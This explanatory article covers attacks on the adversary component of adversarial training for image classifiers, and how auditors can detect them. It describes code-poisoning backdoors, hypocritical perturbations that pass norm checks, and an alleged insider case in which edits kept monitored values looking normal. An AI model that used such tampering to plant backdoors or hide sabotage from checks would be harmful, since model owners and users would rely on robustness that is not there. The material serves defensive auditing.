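# Attacks on the adversary component of adversarial training, and how to detect them

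## How adversarial training works and what its adversary component does

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. Ordinary training fits a model to labelled examples as they are. In adversarial training, before each update, a piece of code called the adversary searches for a small change to the example that makes the model err. The model then learns from the changed example with its correct label. Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers, and most published measurements still come from them.

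The adversary component is the code that produces the changed inputs, and it is a legitimate part of the training pipeline. An attacker is a person or group who tampers with that pipeline.

### Why ordinary training leaves models open

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gives a wrong answer. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports results for a standard network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classified correctly, was 94.78%. Its robust accuracy, the share it classified correctly under attack, was zero when the attack could shift every pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. A robust accuracy figure means little unless it comes with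 the attack used and the limit on the change, which is called the perturbation budget and written $\epsilon$.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's outputs are, over the examples in the data. The objective has no term for inputs close to those examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used simple arithmetic to show how small changes to an input can greatly change a model's output. A linear model multiplies each of its $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the average size of a weight is $m$, shifting every input value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by $\epsilon m n$. Each value changes by only $\epsilon$, but the effect on the output grows with the number of values, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them. On handwritten 3s and 7s,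 a shift of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 raised a linear classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Researchers still disagree about why deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave less linearly along the attack direction than along random ones, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear account. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the problem to patterns in the data that predict the label well but break under tiny changes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples do not use such patterns and are blind spots of one particular set of weights. Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric account, in which the images that a standard network confidently assigns to a class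 spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural images of that class spread over roughly 20, so almost any picture lies close to a region with the wrong label. On any of these accounts, a low loss on the data is weak evidence of a low loss on inputs very close to the data.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the missing term into the objective:

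$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label, $L$ for the loss and $\delta$ for the perturbation. $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, which in most image work are those that change no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. The inner problem, the maximisation, is to find the allowed perturbation that increases the current model's loss the most. The outer problem, the minimisation, is to find weights that keep the loss low even at that perturbation. If a model's loss is low at the true inner maximum, it is guaranteed to be low for every allowed perturbation.

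For a linear classifier with two classes, labelled $-1$ and $+1$, the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst perturbation reduces the classifier's margin, $y(w\cdot x+b)$, by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so training can subtract that amount directly. Deep networks have no such formula, so the adversary component has to search for a perturbation.

### FGSM and PGD

The cheapest search is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

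$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The component runs the image through the model, computes the loss and backpropagates to find the gradient with respect to each pixel. The gradient's sign shows whether a small increase or decrease in that pixel would raise the loss. The component uses only the sign and moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction. With pixel values from 0 to 255 and a budget of 8, a pixel of value 100 becomes 108 or 92. The component then clips the result to the valid pixel range.

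One step is accurate only if the loss rises steadily in a straight line. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The search usually begins at a random point within the budget. The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 within a budget of 8. Suppose the pixel of value 100 starts at 103 and the gradient stays positive. The pixel moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection reduces to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. Seven steps of 2 total 14, which exceeds the budget, so the search can reach an edge of the allowed range from most starting points and still reverse direction. PGD-10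 is the same procedure with ten steps.

### One batch through the pipeline

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reimplements more than twenty adversarial training methods in one codebase. In its CIFAR-10 settings, for example, each batch holds 128 images.

The data loader reads the images and labels. Every later stage treats the labels as correct, including the adversary component, which needs the right answer to move away from it. Before training starts, the pipeline sets aside 1,000 images for validation.

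Augmentation code then pads each image by four pixels, crops it at random and flips some images horizontally. This variety also helps in ordinary training. The augmented image becomes the $x$ in the formulas above. This matters to an auditor because the adversary component measures its budget from $x$, so the budget doesn't count any changes the augmentation code made.

The adversary component receives the augmented images, the labels and the current model, and returns perturbed images. It also depends on configuration values for the budget, step size, number of steps and pixel scale. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes one design, in which the component adds random noise, takes one gradient step of varying size and clips the result to the valid pixel range, without projecting it back to the budget.

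Next, the loss code runs the perturbed images through the model and compares the outputs with the labels. It has no independent measure of how damaging the perturbations could have been, so a batch of weak ones just produces a lower loss. The optimiser turns that loss into a gradient and updates the weights from the gradient alone, without checking the images. Pan and Yao also keep a running average of the weights, a common addition that smooths out the noise of single updates.

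Logging code records the loss, and often the accuracy, on the same perturbed images. These values depend on both the adversary component and the model, so a reader of the log cannot separate their effects.

The last step is to choose a checkpoint, the saved copy of the weights that goes into use. Pan and Yao keep the one with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on the 1,000 validation images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, explain why this choice cannot be based on the training loss. In their CIFAR-10 run, the error under a ten-step PGD attack was 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and had risen to 51.4% by the end, although the training loss kept falling. This was ordinary overfitting, without tampering. Choosing by validation accuracy avoids this problem only to the extent that the validation attack works, and many pipelines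 call the same PGD function for training and validation, so a fault in that function would affect both.

### How well the component solves the inner problem

The min-max objective's guarantee holds only for the true inner maximum, which nobody can compute for a deep network of practical size. Mądry and colleagues gathered evidence that PGD comes close. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They acknowledged that there might still be isolated perturbations with much higher loss that gradient methods rarely find.

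The outer problem also depends on the inner one when the pipeline updates the weights, because it takes the gradient at the perturbed image as though the perturbation were fixed. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, supports this for smooth functions at an exact maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that deep networks are not smooth and that PGD does not find an exact maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which a point short of the maximum has a zero gradient, so training stops improving. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, Latorre et al. (2023) give a counterexample in which even an optimal adversarial example yields an update that raises the robust loss. Yet PGD gave better results than their own corrected method on networks of a common type. They wrote that current theory cannot explain why,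 so the case for PGD rests mostly on measured results.

Training on perturbations found by a search protected a network far better than training on random ones in an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues. They trained one network on perturbations found by FGSM and another on random noise that moved every pixel by the same amount as FGSM did. When attacked with FGSM, the network trained on noise had an error rate of 86.2%, barely below the 89.4% of an ordinary network, while the network trained on FGSM perturbations had an error rate of 17.9%.

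A weak search causes a similar failure. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large budget, the networks overfitted to those examples and showed no robustness to PGD. The adversary component in that experiment implemented FGSM correctly. An attacker could therefore produce a fragile model just by making the component search badly, without making it crash or exceed its budget.

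Robustness measurements, like adversarial training, depend on the strength of the attack used. The best-known CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, accuracy under any given attack is an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy, since a stronger attack may lower it.

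Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two reasons why plain PGD overstates robustness. First, its step size is fixed, and a poor choice stalls the search. Second, its usual loss, cross-entropy, flattens out when a model is very confident. Multiplying all of a model's raw output scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it can make the gradient round to zero, which leaves PGD without a direction to step in.

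Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, using cross-entropy;
- the same search with a loss that rescaling the scores does not affect, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries to the model.

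AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as robustly classified only if all four fail. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but two of more than 50 published models, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 models. The researchers who reported the original figures were trying to test their own defences properly.

### The usual checks

Someone who runs such a pipeline normally has five measurements to hand.

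- The perturbation norm measures how far the component's output lies from its input, whatever the direction.
- The training loss measures how badly the current model does on the perturbed images that the component supplied.
- Clean accuracy measures how often the model is right on unaltered test images.
- Accuracy on the pipeline's own adversarial examples measures how well the model resists this particular component at this point in training.
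- Held-out PGD accuracy measures how often the model is right on images outside the training set after a PGD attack with stated steps and budget.

The perturbation norm, the training loss and the accuracy on the pipeline's own adversarial examples are all computed from the adversary component's output. Clean accuracy does not involve the component. Held-out PGD accuracy can be an independent check if the attack code, budget and images all come from outside the training pipeline.

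### Adversarial training in 2026

Pan (2026) writes in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* that adversarial training is still the most reliable known defence against adversarial examples, but that it takes an order of magnitude more computation than ordinary training. This is because a ten-step attack adds ten forward-and-backward passes through the model to the one that the weight update needs.

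One-step methods cut the extra passes to one, and as of 2026 the better ones produce networks nearly as robust as those from PGD training. On CIFAR-10, Pan and Yao trained a network with PGD and weight averaging in 7,027 seconds, and it reached 50.49% accuracy under AutoAttack. LIET, a one-step method, took 2,605 seconds and reached 49.99%. Plain FGSM training took 1,996 seconds and reached 37.28%.

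Training with one-step attacks saves time but risks catastrophic overfitting, in which a model suddenly loses almost all resistance to stronger attacks while still resisting the weak one it trains on. Results also vary with the random seed. One method in the benchmark, ELLE, averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points, so a single fragile model is poor evidence of tampering. Teymourian and colleagues add that several one-step methods avoid collapse only after extensive tuning for each dataset and model, which offsets some of the time saved.

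Making a model robust also lowers its clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at a budget of 8/255 has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model has 99.5% clean accuracy. On average, robust models in that category fell 7.59 points short of ordinary models with the same or a closely related architecture. Some drop in clean accuracy is therefore normal in a sound pipeline, and the lack of one is a reason to recheck the robust accuracy.

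Because adversarial training takes so much computation, some researchers hope to do it only once, while pretraining a large model that others then adapt. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives theoretical support for this idea in a simplified setting. If it works at scale, many users will depend on an adversary component that they never ran and may be unable to inspect. Developers of general-purpose AI systems also train against inputs designed to elicit unsafe outputs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this "a standard but flawed defense" that has made safeguards much harder to circumvent but does not stop the best current attacks.

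## Who could alter the adversary component, and to what end

A threat model is a written statement of who might attack a system, what access they have and what they want. A training pipeline's threat model should come before the choice of checks, because a check is only good evidence if the attacker could not have changed the code or data behind it. For example, someone who can edit a pipeline's PGD function controls the training examples and often the validation accuracy.

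The threat model should list everyone who can reach the pipeline, including outside suppliers, and record what each of them can read, what they can change, and what they or their code can store between batches. Storage matters because code that counts batches can work properly during a short test and misbehave later. The threat model should also record what the attacker wants and which measurements they would have to keep normal to avoid notice. The auditor can then discount any of the usual checks that depend on something this attacker could have changed.

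Access here means what people can actually do, which may be more than company policy allows. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes a criminal case in Beijing that depended on this difference. A company moved one department's data to a new computing cluster and told the staff that they no longer had permission to use the old one. In September 2024 an engineer surnamed Wang logged in to the old cluster with an existing account and ran a command to delete another department's folder, which held models and training data. The command ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff stopped it, and it affected about 89 terabytes. Wang was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison and lost an appeal in June 2026. Wang did not tamper with training code, but the same login might have allowed it.

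### Four kinds of access

An attacker who can reach only the training data might be a labelling contractor, or someone who posts pictures online that the organisation later collects. This attacker can read and change the images and labels they handle, but only before training begins. They have no code in the pipeline, so they can't store information between batches or react to the model as it learns. They can't alter the adversary component, but they can alter the images it starts from, and those changes don't count towards its perturbation budget. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) reports that hypocritical perturbations, small changes that make training images seem easier to classify than they are, are enough to hinder conventional adversarial training. That result assumes the attacker perturbs the entire training set, which few contractors could do.

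An attacker could also work through a third-party library. Most organisations do not write attack or augmentation code from scratch, and outsiders sometimes take over published packages, as happened with the Python library LiteLLM. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call an attacker who supplies only code "blind", because they never see the training data, the training run or the finished model.

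The code itself, however, runs in the middle of the pipeline. An attack library receives the images, the labels and the current model because it needs all three. An augmentation function usually needs only the images and perhaps the labels, so a request for the model is a reason to inspect it. But Python does not restrict a function to the inputs it is passed, and library code normally runs with the same permissions as the training script, so it may be able to read or change the weights directly. It can also store information between batches. The attacker sees that information only if the code sends it out, and can change the code's behaviour only through a new release or some outside channel.

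Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used this kind of access to plant a backdoor by changing the code that computes the loss. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries the attacker's trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) notes that the attack has a high success rate even though the attacker needs no knowledge of the model. It also says that code poisoning has the most potential victims of any backdoor method, because it targets code that many people share. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) adds that unit tests would miss such code, because its author designs it to preserve normal training behaviour. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote in 2020 that manual code review was the only defence against malicious code in open-source machine-learning frameworks, and that it was unclear how many private copies of those frameworks were reviewed.

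Someone who can change the organisation's own training code has the widest access. This could be an employee, a contractor or an intruder with stolen credentials. They can usually read the data, settings, logs and saved models. They can change the adversary component and its budget or step count, and often the validation attack and logging code too. Their code can store any data between batches. Unlike a library's author, they can also watch the results, read colleagues' bug reports and revise the tampering in response. Mandatory review limits this attacker only if the machines run the reviewed code. A person who can log in to a training machine may be able to edit its installed libraries without touching the repository.

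The last kind of access is control of one participant in a distributed run. In federated learning, several participants train on their own data and send weight updates to a central server, which combines them into one model. Each participant runs its own copy of the adversary component, so a malicious participant can replace its copy and keep any records it wants between rounds, but it cannot edit the code of the server or the other participants. The server receives the weight updates but not the perturbed images, and it has to rely on the participant's own reports of perturbation size and training loss.

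*Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (2021) sets out a threat model for this situation. The malicious participants cannot tell when the server will include them in a round, but they can coordinate when it does. They know how the server combines updates and which updates the honest participants send. Knowing the honest updates is an assumption generous to the attacker, since many real participants would see only their own update and the combined model. It makes sense for testing a defence, but an auditor should not assume that every malicious participant knows this much.

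### Three aims

An attacker may want a general loss of robustness, so that small perturbations fool the finished model as easily as they fool one trained without an adversary. Anyone who can later submit inputs to the model can exploit this. With a backdoor, only people who know the trigger can exploit the model, which can stay robust against everyone else. An attacker who wants to spoil a project or waste its computing time may aim for a general loss of accuracy, which requires no access to the model after training.

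A general loss of accuracy shows up in clean accuracy almost by definition. A backdoor does not show up there, because ordinary test images do not carry the trigger. A general loss of robustness is even harder to notice because it tends to raise clean accuracy, so someone who compared an ordinary network with a robust one on clean accuracy alone would usually choose the ordinary one.

A backdoor also leaves something specific to look for, since the attacker has to choose a trigger and teach the model to respond to it. A weakened search leaves no trigger to find, and a wrong setting or a bug could also have caused it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the test attack may itself be too weak, so even a robust accuracy figure may not show whether the search was weakened.

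The damage depends on how far the attacker weakens the search. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports how robust accuracy changed with the number of attack steps in untampered training. Going from 4 steps to 8 raised it by 2.59 percentage points, going from 8 to 10 added 0.75, and going from 10 to 16 added 0.51. An attacker who cut the step count from 8 to 4 might therefore lower robust accuracy by only two or three points, which an auditor could easily attribute to chance. The experiments adjusted the step size to suit the number of steps, so cutting the steps alone could do more harm. To make robust accuracy collapse, the attacker would probably need a much weaker search, or one that moves in the wrong direction.

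Some attackers would also want a model that passes the standard tests. The attacker in *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* wants high clean accuracy, high accuracy under ordinary PGD and a hidden weakness that can be exploited within the same perturbation budget. The weakness can come from a training method that defeats standard PGD but not an attacker who knows how to rescale the model's outputs. In that case there is no backdoor, and a search for triggers would find nothing. An auditor who expects this attacker needs a stronger test than the PGD function in the pipeline.

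### The ByteDance case

The best-documented dispute over an insider's interference with model training comes from ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, though it was not an attack on adversarial training. In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for malicious interference with model training tasks. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reported that the company denied any effect on its online business, commercial projects or large models. Social media rumours had claimed that the interference involved 8,000 processors and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars, figures ByteDance called "seriously exaggerated".

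According to Xu (2024), in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*, ByteDance alleged in a notice of 5 November 2024 that the intern had tampered with code in June and July to disrupt training, out of frustration over how the team divided its resources. A Beijing court accepted the company's lawsuit on 25 November. ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

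The intern, Tian Keyu, denied any wrongdoing during the investigation and blamed another intern, according to company insiders cited in Marketing-Interactive's *ByteDance sues former intern for US$1.1m over code attack on model training*. In a podcast in October 2026, Tian admitted to part of the allegation. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports Tian's account that a program written with the help of GPT had stopped or stalled a fellow intern's jobs about five times in about ten days, because that intern kept stopping other people's jobs. Tian denied wanting the computing power. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) adds that Tian denied affecting anyone else's experiments or ever blaming another person.

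Former colleagues then published a statement that alleges far more. According to 字母榜's summary, the interference lasted from March to the end of July 2024 and affected two projects, one on image generation and one on video. The former colleagues accuse Tian of editing the source code of PyTorch, the library that ran the training, on the company's machines. They also describe random noise being added to a model's weights, which were then rescaled to their original norm. If that happened, checking the norm alone would not have revealed the change. 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026) describes other alleged edits that kept the monitored values looking normal, and acknowledges that its timeline rests mainly on the accusers' account.

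The colleagues also allege that Tian attended the meetings about the failures and adapted the code to what the team planned to examine next. By their account, the team found altered data-loading code on one machine on 30 July, and login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used that machine. Tian said at the time that the visit was to study the code. If this account is true, the lesson for auditors is to keep login records and investigation plans away from people who can change the training code.

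No court had confirmed the colleagues' allegations by mid-October 2026. The court of first instance ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, but rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan in damages and its demand for an apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending. According to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), Bloomberg saw a copy of the ruling and reported that Tian also had to forfeit all wages. But Tian says the 500,000 yuan itself corresponds to three years of wages plus some of the company's legal costs.

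Tian's admission shows that an insider interfered with a colleague's training runs. The edits to shared library code would be a closer parallel to a tampered adversary component, but they are only alleged.

### The closest published evidence

A brief search of preprints in December 2026 found no experiment in which someone maliciously replaced the inner attack of a centralised adversarial training run, though one may exist under a different description. The federated attack comes closest because it targets the adversarial training procedure, but it relies on a server that cannot see what the participants do. For the other kinds of access, an auditor has to reason from attacks on the data, attacks on neighbouring code and the ByteDance dispute.

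| Access | Closest published evidence | What the attacker changed | Bearing on the adversary component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data only | *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* | Every training image | Indirect: the data hindered adversarial training, but the component was intact |
| Third-party library | *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* | The code that computes the loss | Indirect: tampered code beside the component, used to plant a backdoor |
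| The organisation's own training code | The ByteDance case, as told by 凤凰网科技 and 字母榜 | A colleague's running jobs (admitted); shared library code (alleged) | Indirect: real interference by an insider, but no adversarial training |
| One participant's share of a distributed run | *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* | The participant's own training and the update it sent | Direct for federated training, indirect for a centralised run |

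## Checking the size of the perturbations

A norm check tests whether the adversary component moved any input further than the perturbation budget allows. Most image work uses the max norm, so the code subtracts the original image from the perturbed one and compares the largest change in any pixel value with $\epsilon$. If trusted code outside the component does this on the images the model actually trains on, a pass proves that every change stayed within the budget. The check would catch a PGD component that had lost its projection step, for example. Some legitimate one-step methods skip that step on purpose, so an auditor should first find out which method the pipeline is meant to run.

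Checking the size of a perturbation does not show which direction each value moved. The direction matters because adversarial training teaches the model to resist perturbations only if they raise its loss.

The max norm also misses some simpler faults. It depends only on the value that changed most, so a component that moves one of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by the full budget gets the same score as one that moves them all. A component that returns the image unchanged also passes. Another fault is a budget in the wrong units. A budget of 8/255 is meant for pixel values between 0 and 1. If the values run from 0 to 255, the same setting moves a pixel by about 0.03 of one brightness level, which is far too little, but the log still shows a norm of 8/255. An auditor can catch these faults by recording both the average and the largest change as fractions of the pixel range. Neither figure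 helps if the component changes every value by the full budget but moves some of them in the wrong direction.

### A linear example

Logistic regression is a linear classifier trained with the loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin. FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation for this model, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, so we can work through a small example by hand.

Suppose the classifier has three inputs with weights $w = (1, -0.5, 0.25)$. The correct label is $+1$, the clean margin is 0.2, and each input may change by up to 0.1. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $w\cdot\delta$. To do the most damage, the adversary component lowers the first input, raises the second and lowers the third, each by 0.1. The margin falls by $0.1 \times (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.175$, which leaves 0.025. If the component reverses all three moves, the margin rises to 0.375. If it reverses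 only the second and third, the margin falls by $0.1 - 0.05 - 0.025 = 0.025$, which leaves 0.175.

| Perturbation | $\delta$ | Max norm | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.598 |
| True worst case | (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.681 |
| Reversed | (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1) | 0.1 | 0.375 | 0.523 |
| Mixed | (−0.1, −0.1, +0.1) | 0.1 | 0.175 | 0.609 |

The three perturbations have the same Euclidean length, about 0.173, and the same total change, 0.3, so switching to another norm would not distinguish them. An auditor could also require the loss to be higher on perturbed inputs than on clean ones. The reversed perturbation fails this test, but the mixed one passes despite reducing the margin by only a seventh of the possible amount.

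There are eight ways to move all three inputs by the full amount. Four of them raise the loss, and the mixed perturbation is the weakest of the four. An input with 3,072 values has $2^{3072}$ such combinations, so someone who controls the component can choose almost any strength of attack, from the true worst case to no effect, without changing the perturbation's norm.

### Full-size perturbations in the wrong direction

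Random noise is the simplest perturbation with a normal size and no useful direction. In the experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues described earlier, a network trained on full-budget random noise resisted FGSM barely better than an ordinary network. They explain that zero-mean noise has no expected effect on a linear score and often lowers the loss. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) also reports that training on random noise did not help against adversarial examples. The researchers used the noise as a comparison, but a tampered component that produced the same noise would presumably do the same harm.

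A perturbation can also be chosen to make an input easier for the model. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "hypocritical example" for a misclassified input that has been changed, within the budget, so that the model classifies it correctly. The researchers found these examples by running PGD to lower the loss instead of raising it. Later work uses "hypocritical perturbation" for any change within the budget that lowers the loss.

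The experiments altered the test images but not the training. With a budget of 8/255, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network went from 94.4% accuracy to 100%, and a network trained on data with 90% noisy labels went from 9.8% to 100%. Even a simple untrained network with random weights went from 8.56% to 99.56%. Accuracy on perturbed images is therefore worthless as evidence of robustness if the same faulty function perturbs the validation images, since almost any model would score well.

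A pipeline can contain loss-lowering perturbations without having been tampered with. *Squeeze Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) describes a method that uses them, which it calls "collaborative examples". For each image, the method finds one perturbation that raises the loss and another that lowers it, and trains the model to give similar outputs for both. An auditor who finds perturbations that lower the loss should check whether the documented method uses them and whether each is paired with one that raises it.

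### Altered data with an intact component

The most detailed evidence on hypocritical perturbations in adversarial training comes from *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, in which Tao and colleagues altered the stored training images before training began. The adversary component was ordinary PGD and worked correctly throughout. They call this a stability attack, and its aim was to lower the finished model's robust accuracy.

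They first analysed a simple statistical model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and every feature of the input is normally distributed around a mean that depends on the label:

$$x_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma^2), \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, \sigma^2)$$

The first feature is robust because its mean is one unit from zero, so a small change cannot reverse it. The other $d$ features are non-robust. Each has a mean of only $\eta$, which is much smaller than 1, but together they predict the label well.

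The paper's natural classifier, the most accurate one on clean data, uses all the features, with weights $(1, \eta, \dots, \eta)$. The robust classifier has weights $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$, so it ignores the weak features. With $\eta = 0.1$, $d = 300$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, both classifiers are almost always right on clean data. An attack with a budget of $\epsilon = 2\eta = 0.2$ moves each weak feature's mean from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$, so it points to the wrong label. By the paper's formulas, the natural classifier is then right less than 0.01% of the time, while the robust classifier is still right 99.9% of the time.

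Ordinary adversarial training on clean data would favour the robust classifier, since the adversary component reverses the weak features' correlation with the label and the model learns to ignore them. The paper's second theorem shows how an attacker can prevent this by moving every stored feature towards its correct label by $\epsilon$. In the example, a weak feature's mean goes from $0.1y$ to $0.3y$. During training, the component finds the true worst case and moves the feature back by 0.2, to $0.1y$. The two shifts cancel, so adversarial training on the altered data becomes the same problem as ordinary training on clean data, and the best linear solution is the natural classifier. After training, a real attack moves an unaltered input from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$, where the classifier fails.

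Every perturbation in this training run has the right size and direction for the image the component received, so a norm check detects no problem.

The direction of the stored change also matters. The paper's first theorem covers an attacker who moves the stored features away from the correct label, again by $\epsilon$. For budgets of at least $\eta/2$ and below 1/2, adversarial training still gives the robust classifier, because the component pushes the weak features even further from the label, making them useless to the model.

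### The CIFAR-10 experiment

To test the idea on images, the researchers first trained a network, the crafting model, for ten epochs with a small adversarial budget of 2/255. They used 100 steps of PGD to find changes of up to 8/255 that lowered this network's loss, and added them to all the training images. They then trained a new ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on these images with PGD-10 at the usual budget of 8/255. They averaged the results over three runs.

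| Training data | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 82.17% | 56.63% | 50.63% | 46.99% |
| Altered to raise a network's loss | 77.35% | 53.93% | 49.95% | 46.13% |
| Altered to lower the crafting model's loss | 88.07% | 47.93% | 37.61% | 35.44% |

The hypocritical perturbations reduced AutoAttack accuracy by 11.55 percentage points, while loss-raising perturbations from an earlier method reduced it by less than one. The hypocritical perturbations also raised clean accuracy by almost six points, which the paper notes makes the attack harder to spot. The pattern was the same on three other image datasets. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, clean accuracy rose from 93.95% to 96.06% and AutoAttack accuracy fell from 50.50% to 35.43%.

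The attacker does not need to know which network the victim will train, because perturbations made with a ResNet-18 also worked against five other architectures. For a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 53.91% to 41.07%. Crafting the perturbations for CIFAR-10 took only about 36 minutes.

A further experiment supports the explanation that the damaged model relies more on brittle patterns. The researchers used the damaged model and a model trained on clean data to build one new training set each. They gave every image a randomly chosen wrong label and perturbed it slightly to move the model's output towards that label. A person would still see the original object, so only brittle patterns connected the images to their new labels. On ordinary test images, a new classifier trained on the clean-data model's set reached 27.46% accuracy, while one trained on the damaged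 model's set reached 56.77%.

### What carries over to a tampered component

The cancellation argument applies to the component's code as well as to the data. Training produced a fragile classifier in the Gaussian model because the total change from the original input was zero. A component that returned its input unchanged would have the same effect on clean data. A component that moved every feature towards the correct label would do more harm. In the example above, the model would train on means of $1.2y$ and $0.3y$, and the best linear weights would be proportional to 1.2 and 0.3. Relative to the robust feature, the classifier would then rely on each weak feature two and a half times as much as the natural classifier does. This analysis extends the model to a case the paper does not cover.

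The CIFAR-10 figures do not apply to a tampered component, which would normally compute new changes against the current weights for every batch. The stored changes in that experiment came from a separate network and stayed the same from epoch to epoch, so the new network could learn them as patterns in the data. A fully reversed component might also be easier to notice with a deep network than the linear calculation suggests. Hypocritical perturbations can make even an untrained network look accurate, so the training loss could be low from the start and the network might learn little, which would reduce its clean accuracy. An attacker who wants to stay hidden seems better off with a perturbation that raises the loss a little, like the mixed one in the linear example, but neither prediction has experimental support.

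The two attacks also leave different evidence, so an auditor needs to check both the images and the component. If someone has altered the data, the component passes any test of its own behaviour, but comparing the images with a trusted copy exposes the change. That comparison finds nothing if someone has altered the component instead, and the evidence is then in the component's incorrect output.

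If no trusted copy of the data exists, ordinary training on the suspect data can help reveal tampering. Hypocritical perturbations raised clean accuracy under adversarial training, but when the researchers trained an ordinary network on the same altered images, clean accuracy fell from 94.23% to 75.92%. Ordinary training also takes much less compute than adversarial training. The test images must come from another source, and a good result would not rule out tampering with the adversary component.

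### Training with a larger budget

*Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* also proposes a defence, which is to train with a larger budget than the finished model has to withstand. In the Gaussian model, the third theorem shows that the exact budget needed is $\epsilon + \eta$. A stored weak feature has a mean of $(\eta + \epsilon)y$, so a component with this budget can reduce that mean to zero. The feature then carries no information about the label, and training can produce the robust classifier. With any smaller budget, some information remains and the classifier still uses the weak features.

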